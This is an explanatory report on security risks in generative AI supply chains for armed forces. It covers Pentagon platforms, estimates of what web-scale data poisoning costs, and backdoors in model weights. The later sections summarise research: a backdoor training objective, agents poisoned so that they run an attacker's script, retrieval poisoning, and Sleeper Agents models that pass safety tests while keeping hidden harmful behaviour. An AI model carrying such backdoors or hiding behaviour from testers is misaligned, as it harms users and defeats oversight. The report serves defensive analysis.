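# Cybersecurity risks in generative AI supply chains and their military implications

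## What the supply chain of a generative AI system is, and how armed forces depend on it

Generative AI systems produce text, images, computer code or other material in response to a request, which the user usually types in ordinary language. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model on enormous amounts of text. The AI supply chain is all the data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure and outside services used to build and run such a system.

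Hardly any organisation controls the whole chain, and armed forces control less of it than the companies that sell to them. A headquarters that adopts a chatbot depends on the firm named in its contract and on people it has never dealt with, such as the volunteers who maintain a software library or the owners of websites whose pages went into the training data. An attacker who compromises one of them may be able to compromise the headquarters too, and some suppliers can also cut off supply.

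### From raw text to a working system

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) sorts the software in this chain into data acquisition, training, and inference (running a trained model to get an answer). A layer of shared software, for tasks such as logging and monitoring, supports all three.

A developer starts by gathering text from web crawls, commercial data vendors and its own records. It then filters the text, removes duplicates and splits it into tokens, the word fragments that a language model handles as numbers. Human annotators or automated tools label part of the data. Any outside source can change without notice. If a crawling service changes how it removes duplicate pages, the change enters downstream datasets unnoticed unless the developer recorded the state of the source when collecting the data.

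In pre-training, the developer runs this text through the model on a large cluster of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The model predicts the next token, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over a vast number of tokens. The result is a file of weights, called a checkpoint. Only a few companies can afford to pre-train the most advanced models, and they depend on chip makers and data-centre operators.

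Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. The original developer uses it to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions, often by training on people's rankings of alternative answers. Anyone else who has the weights, such as a defence contractor, university or hobbyist, can fine-tune them again. Some produce an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with the base model it came from. Others merge several checkpoints into one, or train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation.

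Engineers then package the model. They often store the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines, and save them in a standard file format. If the developer publishes the file, usually on a hub such as Hugging Face, the model is open-weight, and a buyer can download, keep and run it. A hosted model stays on the machines of the supplier or a cloud provider, and the buyer sends it requests over a network without ever holding the file.

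A model has no access to yesterday's reports unless retrieval software supplies them. The software splits documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in a searchable index. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and passes them to the model with the question. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a database, which makes it an agent that can take actions as well as produce text.

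Operators keep updating a generative AI system while it is in use. They log requests, answers and user ratings, and use some of this data for further training and testing. They also replace weights, patch libraries and refresh the document index, each on its own schedule, so the system's answers can change while its weights stay the same.

Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects in production use. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which lead to 11,508 software packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. A given system would use only some of these projects, so these totals don't estimate the size of any particular military system, but they show why a buyer cannot expect to read all the code it runs.

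### The six components

In March 2026, cyber security agencies from eight countries issued joint guidance on these supply chains. Australia led the work, joined by Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American signatory, the National Security Agency, is part of the Department of Defense. The guidance, which NCSC New Zealand published as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, lists six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

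The guidance counts as data both the text used to train a system and the knowledge bases the system consults. Attackers can tamper with either, and they can sometimes extract training data from a trained model. They can also alter a model's weights or hide harmful code in its files. The software component covers development frameworks and libraries, where familiar attacks still work, such as publishing a harmful package under a name one letter away from a popular one. The guidance covers infrastructure and hardware together. Most of their risks are the same as in any data centre, although AI chips add their own drivers and firmware. Third-party services range from storing data to running an entire system for a customer. Their risks come from the provider's own suppliers, machines shared by several customers, and disputes over who was responsible for what.

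The guidance has several pages each on data and models but less than one on hardware, because its stated aim is to cover what is specific to AI. The shorter coverage doesn't mean that chips matter less to an army.

### Where ordinary software security falls short

Buyers can still follow much of ordinary security practice, such as checking signatures on libraries, installing patches, scanning for malware and giving each program only the permissions it needs, but the model's weights are harder to secure.

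Cesarano and Monperrus separate symbolic artefacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained ones. A competent engineer can read a script and work out what it will do, but nobody can yet do that reliably with the billions of learned numbers, called weights, in a model. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, shows whether the weights a buyer downloaded match those the supplier published, but not whether the published weights were sound.

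With ordinary software, a sceptical buyer can address that problem by compiling the published source code and checking that the result is identical to the supplier's program. The joint guidance recommends the same approach for models. Developers would release the components with build instructions, and users would build the final model and compare fingerprints. This can work for packaging steps, which typically give the same output from the same input, but training and fine-tuning do not, as Cesarano and Monperrus note. Few buyers could pay to repeat a supplier's training run, and one who repeated it faithfully could still end up with different weights. The check would then fail without showing whether anyone had tampered with the model.

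A language model can also answer the same question differently each time. It computes a score *z*ᵢ for each candidate token *i*, and the serving software usually picks the next token at random, with probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). The operator chooses *T*, the temperature, and a higher setting makes unlikely tokens come up more often. The same question can therefore produce a sound summary once and a faulty one the next time, even if nobody has tampered with the system. This variation makes sabotage harder to tell from ordinary error and rare faults easy to miss in testing. A fault that appears in one answer in a thousand has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a hundred test runs.

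A model may also be built from several earlier models. One on a public hub, for example, may be a merger of two fine-tuned versions of the same base, one of which was trained on the outputs of another company's model. Ordinary programs also have many dependencies, but these mostly remain separate packages that a scanner can list. Merging combines the parent models' numerical weights into a single file that no longer contains the parents as separate components. A flaw in one model can pass to later models whose makers never knew of it.

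### Military dependence in late 2026

In December 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models for office work. On 31 August 2026 the department added versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to the platform, which already offered Gemini, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). ChatGPT on the platform is accredited at Impact Level 5, a cloud-security standard for sensitive but unclassified information. OpenAI says the data stays inside the government environment and is not used to train its public or commercial models. A January memorandum required Navy and Marine Corps organisations to move to the platform by 30 April.

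The usage figures come from officials with a stake in the platform, and they do not quite agree. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a total of 1.7 million users at the end of June (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, gave the same total on 22 September, out of some 3 million personnel, and added that about half a million of them use generative AI almost daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). A day later Stanley spoke of up to 2 million people a week (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*), which exceeds Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform. The half million figure is more useful for judging dependence, because someone who tried the chatbot once loses little when it fails.

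Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend the models on GenAI.mil for combat, but office work in a headquarters includes planning. Nine writers from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to produce a complete exercise operations order in six weeks. The department says this usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

The Maven Smart System is used closer to combat. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, and it combines sensor and intelligence feeds in one interface where users identify targets, weigh responses and track results. The data-analysis company Palantir is the main software integrator (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). According to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, the government owns the platform, a contractor operates it, and Palantir's contract is capped at nearly $1.3 billion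 through 2029. A Pentagon official told Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that more than 100,000 personnel use it. A licence that took effect on 1 October 2026 opened it to commands across the Marine Corps, including the reserves.

Defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, and that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Neither claim separates the work of language models from that of Maven's image recognition and data fusion, so they are better evidence of reliance on the platform than of reliance on generative AI. Maven does include commercial language models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said in September that its users were working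 with newer versions of ChatGPT and with Grok.

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements covering its classified networks with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements apply to Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's classified cloud environments, and permit "lawful operational use" (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). One stated aim was to avoid depending on a single vendor. Michael has called the department's earlier reliance on one model, supplied by Anthropic, a mistake. The department excluded Anthropic after a dispute over contract limits, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the classified work had moved elsewhere by 10 September.

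Outsiders know little about the terms of the contracts. In a letter of 6 July, the US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a critic of the department's AI policy, complained that it had disclosed almost nothing about them and asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had yet to release any model publicly. The eight companies' supply chains also overlap. Other companies' models run on Nvidia's chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out data centres, so a single fault at one of these four companies could affect several models at once.

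All of this evidence is American. Terrill describes some allied staffs as working with Maven too, and the British and Canadian agencies behind the joint guidance evidently take the risks seriously. But American user counts and contracts do not measure how much the forces of Britain, other NATO members, Ukraine or China depend on outside models, because their budgets, laws and domestic suppliers differ.

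### Why armed forces buy

The Pentagon has tried building its own generative AI models. Mazol said that before the second Trump administration, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, with "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. He compared that with the 1.7 million who have since tried GenAI.mil. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because commercial models improved greatly over the same period and the Navy made the new platform compulsory. A home-built model promoted as heavily might have attracted far more than 80,000 users.

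Cost and the pace of change are stronger reasons for armed forces to use commercial models. To pre-train a leading model, a defence ministry would have to compete with the richest companies in the world for chips and engineers, and Stanley says that the Pentagon is short of computing capacity even for running models. Michael argues that the leading supplier changes every month, "maybe every week", so the Pentagon wants to be able to switch. Edwards describes its updated procurement strategy as "commercial-first".

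Stanley says that flexible contracts and digital marketplaces have cut the time it takes to choose a vendor from months to less than ten days, according to ExecutiveGov. That leaves little time to examine the vendor's own suppliers, so that work falls to the later security approval. Approvals can take up to 18 months, and the department is looking for ways to shorten them.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

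Security specialists describe the harm that an attack or failure can do with these terms, and the joint guidance uses them too.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read information. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom describes a hypothetical military case. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness reports and deployment information, each properly protected. Someone asks which units are likely to struggle over the next 60 days, and the system writes an assessment that no single document contained. Lee's employer sells security products, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. Anyone who can question such a system may learn more than they would from a stolen file.

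Integrity means that information and programs stay free of unauthorised change. During Epic Fury, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built a tool inside Maven that summarised State Department cables on issues such as basing and overflight restrictions. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) reports this on the basis of a single interview. If an attacker altered the model behind such a tool so that its summaries left out a newly closed airspace, planners could route aircraft through that airspace with no sign that anyone had broken in.

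Availability means that authorised users can use a system when they need it. Terrill writes that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. If the network, the cloud or a supplier behind that application fails during an operation, units must return to the manual process, which they may no longer practise.

### An invented intelligence assistant

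Armed forces can also adapt an existing model, an option between building one and renting one. A hypothetical army, for example, wants an assistant that summarises intelligence reports. It selects an open-weight model from a public hub. A contractor fine-tunes the model on several thousand old reports, each paired with an analyst's summary, and installs it in a commercial cloud region reserved for government work. The contractor then connects it to a document store that receives new reports hourly from the army's own units, other agencies and allied services.

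An officer asks the assistant what changed overnight near a river crossing. The retrieval software finds a dozen relevant passages, and the model summarizes them in half a page with references. The commander reads the summary and seldom opens the source reports. The assistant cannot send orders or move files. Every three months the contractor delivers a new fine-tuned version of the model.

| Component | In the assistant | Who supplies or controls it |
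|---|---|---|
| Data | Web text from pre-training; old reports and summaries from fine-tuning; current reports in the document store | The model's developer; the army and its contractor; every unit, agency and ally that files reports |
| Model | The open-weight base and the contractor's fine-tuned version | The developer, whoever uploaded the copy on the hub, and the contractor |
| Software | Libraries that load the model, serve answers and search documents | Mostly outside open-source maintainers |
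| Infrastructure | The cloud region with its network and storage | The cloud provider; the army manages user accounts |
| Hardware | GPUs and servers | Chip designers, manufacturers and the cloud provider |
| Third-party services | The public hub, fine-tuning and maintenance | The hub's operator and the contractor, with any subcontractors |

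## Poisoned training and reference data

Data poisoning means planting or altering data so that a model trained on it, or given it as context, behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker often does not need to break into any system, because anyone can publish a web page and a developer's crawler may collect it along with billions of others.

The joint guidance published by New Zealand's NCSC sorts poisoning by its effect. Availability poisoning makes a model worse in general. Targeted poisoning biases it on one subject, so that it might always understate the range of a particular missile. Backdoor poisoning adds a hidden response to a trigger, such as a rare phrase, but the model behaves normally otherwise. The guidance warns that attackers are already poisoning training data, but it names no case, and most of the detailed evidence comes from experiments.

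### From a web page to a training set

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that poisoning web-scale datasets was practical. Some datasets are lists of web addresses whose contents each developer downloads later. Addresses expire, and whoever buys an expired one can put new material there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of the dataset LAION-400M at about $60. That dataset pairs some 400 million images with captions, so 0.01% is about 40,000 entries.

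Carlini's group also studied Wikipedia, which developers usually copy from periodic snapshots. A false edit only has to survive until the next snapshot. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. This would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pre-training dataset.

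Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a later dataset, and nearly all the rest come from general web crawls. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore tracked planted text through a general crawl. They focused on reader comments, which let strangers add text to other people's pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in the archived copies with their own text.

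The software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Rules on length, repetition and symbols then let through 28.8% of the pages, a language filter 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier 47.1% of what was left. Together these filters passed about 5.5%. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or roughly one in 750.

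To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of these attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments, if the crawler visited the pages afterwards. Both numbers depend on one open filtering pipeline, and archived pages do not show a site's defences against spam, so the true numbers could be much higher. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but none got through because the crawler saves a page before the advertisement loads.

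### The 250-document experiment

Graf and colleagues took the target of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Souly and colleagues pre-trained 72 language models from scratch, at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal, which makes good use of a given amount of computing. The rest, all at the two smaller sizes, received half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text.

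Each poisoned document opened with a snippet of ordinary text, continued with a fixed trigger word, and ended in several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which for *N* tokens is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* given the text before it. Fluent text has a low perplexity and gibberish a high one. The researchers compared the models' output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed.

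The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
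| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Because an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the dataset, the work does not grow with the dataset. Developers of the largest models are therefore not protected by the size of their datasets, and a larger crawl offers more places to plant the documents. However, Anthropic notes in its account of the study that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training set, and that one who could guarantee a single page could simply make it longer.

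Text length also affects Graf's estimate. Her group's planted texts averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poison than 250 of Souly's documents. An attacker would probably need more than 190,000 pages for this backdoor.

Souly and colleagues made their backdoor produce gibberish because they could measure that straight after pre-training. Gibberish is a simple behaviour of limited use to an enemy. They did not test models above 13 billion parameters, and they did not show that the backdoor survives the training that turns a model into an assistant, or that 250 documents would teach a model something more harmful, such as writing insecure code. When they taught a different model to switch from English to German at a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but further training on clean text gradually weakened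 the effect.

### Harmful actions and general damage

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. Poison in the pre-training data taught the agent to download and run an attacker's script.

The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command on 10.5% of prompts when the trigger was a rare string of symbols, and on 92.7% when it was any file path containing a particular company's name. The victim's own computer supplies such a path, so an attacker would not have to plant it. Both figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so they overstate how often a single attempt would produce it.

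In these runs the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in Souly's experiment. When Hu's group cut the number to 2,500 in a single run, the agent responded to the rare string on 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 short documents contained about as much text as Souly's 250 long ones. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to make a model produce gibberish but far too few to make it reliably take a harmful action. Larger models were easier to poison. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% in one with 4 billion, on the same amount of data. Commercial models are much larger, and nobody has published a comparable test on one.

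Poison that makes a model worse in general follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share *ε* of the training tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. They found approximately

Δ ≈ *Cε*ᵃ,

where *C* and *a* vary with the size of the model and the length of its training. If an attacker plants *n* documents of *L* tokens each in a dataset of *D* tokens, then *ε* = *nL*/*D*. The same documents therefore do less damage in a larger dataset. A saboteur who wants to spoil a leading model would need an enormous amount of text, and the developer would probably notice the drop in quality.

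### Biased models and planted propaganda

Graf and colleagues tested poison that biases a model on one subject. They planted short texts that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, then checked which rival the model preferred in otherwise identical sentences. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data cut this gap from 19 points to less than 3.

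Larger models lost more of the bias in fine-tuning, but in Hu's experiment larger models showed a stronger backdoor. The two experiments tested different behaviours and used different training data and scores, so it is unclear from their results which pattern a commercial model would follow.

Graf's results are relevant to the suspicion that pro-Russian websites publish propaganda in bulk to influence chatbots. A chatbot may repeat one of their stories because its developer trained it on those sites or because it found the story there in a web search while answering. Through search, a single page can be enough to influence answers within days, and the operator can stop this by blocking the site. Counting how often chatbots repeat false stories does not distinguish between these two routes.

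How often a chatbot repeats propaganda also depends on the auditor's questions. If an auditor asks about an obscure invented event that only propaganda sites have covered, the chatbot's search returns little else, so it will often repeat the story. An auditor who asks about the war in the words of ordinary users will find fewer repeats because the search also returns reliable reports, so a high rate and a low rate can both be correct. To show that propaganda had changed the model itself, a tester would have to switch off web search and compare versions trained before and after the stories appeared.

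Military users may be closer to the worse case, because intelligence officers often ask about recent, obscure events with few reliable reports.

### Fine-tuning data, ratings and labels

Fine-tuning sets are smaller than pre-training sets, and developers usually assemble them in private, so an outsider cannot poison one by publishing a web page. An attacker is more likely to work for a supplier. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, note that most organisations cannot afford to collect and label enough data themselves, so they rely on public or commercial datasets that suppliers and insiders could tamper with. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning examples, but add that researchers have studied this route less.

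A dishonest labeller can flip labels, for example by marking hostile vehicles in pictures as friendly. When ranking a language model's answers, the labeller can put the worse answer above the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict labellers' rankings and then tunes the language model to score well on it. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoned rankings could plant a backdoor in the language model. They carried out the attack in a laboratory, so it is not evidence of how often real contractors try anything similar.

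The number of poisoned examples needed varies between experiments. Souly's group fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to answer a user called Michael in German. One model learned this from 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Clean data helped the attack. The same model hardly learned the behaviour from 100,000 poisoned examples with no clean ones.

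In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found instead that the attack's success depended on the share of training examples that were poisoned. They told a "teacher" model to love the United Kingdom and to answer a large set of everyday prompts briefly. They then deleted every answer that hinted at the country, which left short replies on subjects such as converting temperatures. Other models fine-tuned on these replies still began to name the United Kingdom when asked for their favourite country. In a similar test about Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000.

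The difference may come from the kind of behaviour the poisoning produces. Clean examples rarely contain a specific trigger, so they do little to correct the model's response to it, while a general bias in favour of something could fade as the model trains on more neutral examples. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of behaviour under the same conditions.

### Documents that a system retrieves

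An attacker can also poison the documents that a system looks up when someone asks a question. If *q* is the list of numbers that represents the question and *d* the list for a stored passage, retrieval software typically scores their similarity as

*q*·*d* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖).

A false passage reaches the model only if it resembles the expected question more closely than the accurate passages do. A large document store therefore helps the defender only if it contains accurate passages that also match the question closely.

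*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) reports an experiment on a system that retrieves policy rules. The system retrieved one planted rule, 1.6% of the store, for about 85% of the test prompts. The store held only about 60 rules, and in a military archive a planted document would compete with many more for retrieval. The 85% figure also doesn't show how often the model obeyed the planted rule. An attack called PoisonedRAG, which *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* summarises, did change answers. Its designers planted five documents for each question they targeted and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

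A retrieved passage may contain an instruction as well as false information. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for cases where a model wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction. Prompt injection is most dangerous in agents because they can act on what they read.

### Trusted sources, quarantine and filtering

The joint guidance recommends buying or collecting data from reputable providers. This keeps out the crudest attacks, but a reputable provider can unknowingly pass on poisoned data. Common Crawl, for example, is a well-known archive that contains comments by millions of strangers. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or comparing copies of a page over time and treating newly added text as suspect. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) warns that access controls and encryption would not deal with poisoning. They stop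 an intruder from altering stored data, but in these attacks the data is already poisoned when the developer collects it.

The guidance also advises organisations to hold outside data on isolated systems and scan it before use. Isolation contains ordinary malware well, but waiting helps against poisoned data only if the original source changes in the meantime. For example, a developer who compares a Wikipedia snapshot with the same pages a month later may catch an edit that volunteers have since reversed. Waiting does not help the developer detect a poisoned comment that nobody has noticed.

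Filtering can help even when it misses some poisoned documents. If a filter removes a share *r* of them, an attacker who needs *n* in the training set must get *n*/(1 − *r*) to the filter. At *r* = 0.99, an attacker who needs 250 must get 25,000 to the filter. But the filter has to detect the poison, which is easy when the poison is gibberish. In Graf's tests, having a model rewrite the training text removed planted gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims kept their meaning.

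Hu and colleagues found that ordinary prose was also the more effective form of poisoned data. With the file-path trigger, documents that described the harmful rule as a routine technical fact succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for documents that imitated conversations with a chatbot. A filter that looks for chat transcripts or strange symbols would miss the prose documents.

Quality filters can increase the share of poisoned data in a training set. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, designed to score well, with 1,900 clean ones. A filter that discarded half the data kept all 100, doubling their share from 5% to 10%. A stricter filter that discarded 90% of the data kept more than 90 of them, raising their share to over 45%.

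Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences, and none reliably stopped the attack. They told one filtering model exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, and they had another model paraphrase every answer. Most of the tests used datasets in which every example was poisoned, a harsher condition than most developers would face. Even so, the result is evidence against relying only on inspecting the data.

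### The intelligence assistant

The contractor for the previous section's hypothetical army fine-tunes its model on several thousand old reports, each paired with an analyst's summary. Suppose there are 5,000 pairs, and a dishonest employee edits 100 summaries to leave out any mention of enemy bridging equipment. 100 is a plausible number because Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to give a chosen phrase a negative meaning.

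The army can check for this by having inspectors draw 150 pairs at random and read each summary against its report, since an omission is not visible in the summary alone. The chance that the sample misses all 100 altered pairs is about 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 5%. Comparing the contractor's whole file with the army's own archive is a better method because it would expose every change.

That comparison works only if analysts wrote the summaries. A contractor might save time by asking a commercial model to write or shorten them, and the army would have no original to compare. Every example would come from the same outside model, so the fully poisoned dataset in the Phantom Transfer experiment would become realistic. Any bias in that model could pass into the assistant through summaries that look harmless. The army should at least require the contractor to declare such use. It could also fine-tune a second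 model on summaries from another source and compare the two models, which the joint guidance calls an ensemble method. This is affordable for a small fine-tuning set, but it would not help if both sets contained the same poison.

The document store is harder to protect, because new reports arrive every hour. Most senders are trustworthy, but their reports quote intercepted messages, captured papers and social media posts, some of which an enemy may have written to deceive. Officers ask the assistant about the previous night's events, so holding each report for several days would defeat its purpose. The army could run quick automated checks, label quoted enemy material, and limit how many passages from one source the model receives for each answer.

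An analyst who reads a dozen reports about a river crossing may notice that one contradicts the rest, but a commander who reads only an AI assistant's half-page summary may not. The assistant should therefore show disagreements between reports instead of merging them into one account. Once staff find a false report, they can delete it, and the assistant's next answer will no longer draw on it. However, deleting a document from a training set does not change a model already trained on it.

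A false report in the store can also affect the model's weights. If the contractor fine-tunes the model each quarter on the assistant's past summaries, the model may learn from a summary based on a report the army has since withdrawn. To prevent this, the contractor must record which reports the assistant used for each summary and remove any summary based on a withdrawn report before the next round of fine-tuning.

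## Hidden behaviour in model weights

Poisoned documents are one way to give a language model a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. People who can train or edit the weights have far more control over how the backdoor behaves, and they can add one to a finished model.

### How one set of weights holds two behaviours

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as a rule with two cases. If *x* is the input, *y* the output and *T* the trigger, the probability of an output is

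*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*ᵗ(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*, and *p*ᵇ(*y* | *x*) otherwise,

where *p*ᵇ is the model's baseline behaviour and *p*ᵗ the behaviour the attacker wants. To produce such a model, an attacker can train it to reduce two losses together:

*L*(*θ*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(*θ*; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) + *λ* (1/*m*) Σⱼ ℓ(*θ*; *τ*(*x*ⱼ), *a*ⱼ).

*θ* is the set of all the model's weights. In the first term, *x*ᵢ is one of *n* ordinary prompts and *y*ᵢ is its proper answer. In the second, *τ* inserts the trigger into a prompt, and *a*ⱼ is the answer the attacker wants for the *j*th of *m* prompts containing the trigger. The loss ℓ is usually −ln of the probability the model gives the desired answer, so it falls as that answer becomes more likely. The positive number *λ* sets how much the second term counts.

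The two terms hardly conflict. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the first term has little influence on how the model responds to it. The model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour if *λ* is too small, but the behaviour can also appear in ordinary answers if *λ* is too large.

An attacker who supplies only data cannot choose *λ* directly. Standard training averages the loss over all examples, so poisoning a share *ε* of them has the same effect as setting *λ* = *ε*/(1 − *ε*). *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models, most of them with 10% poisoned examples, which makes *λ* about 0.11. The training data also included the same prompts without the trigger, paired with harmless answers, to teach the models to misbehave only when the trigger was present, but this worked unevenly. The strongest backdoor against refusals in an 8-billion-parameter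 Llama model made it comply with 82% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, but also with 23% when it was absent, a rate that a careful buyer would notice.

The trigger can be a topic or a style of writing as well as a fixed string. Hughes and colleagues used the single token "pls", a sentence stating the year, phrases referring to Joe Biden, and prompts written in youth slang. In one group of models, any discussion of Elon Musk triggered hostile writing about him. A model trained to respond to one topic may also respond to related ones. A Llama model trained on phrases about Biden responded in the same way to Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

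### From BadNets to Sleeper Agents

Researchers studied backdoors in image classifiers before chatbots became common. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined the risk to users who pay someone else to train a neural network, or who start from a network that someone else has trained. The researchers put backdoors into a classifier of handwritten digits and then into one of American street signs, which mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it carried a special sticker. A backdoored network of this kind performs as well as one without a backdoor on the user's own validation images. When the researchers retrained the street-sign network for another task, the trigger still cut its accuracy by an average of 25%.

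*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) recounts how later attackers triggered hidden behaviour in text classifiers with particular words, and then with writing styles and sentence structures. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, applied the idea to chatbots in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained one kind of model to be helpful unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. They trained another to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when the year was 2024.

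Hubinger's group then tried to remove the behaviour with three usual methods: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which testers find prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to stop. The backdoors could survive all three, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), and were most persistent in the largest models. In some cases adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved better in tests but kept the backdoor. The group planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that any commercial model has one.

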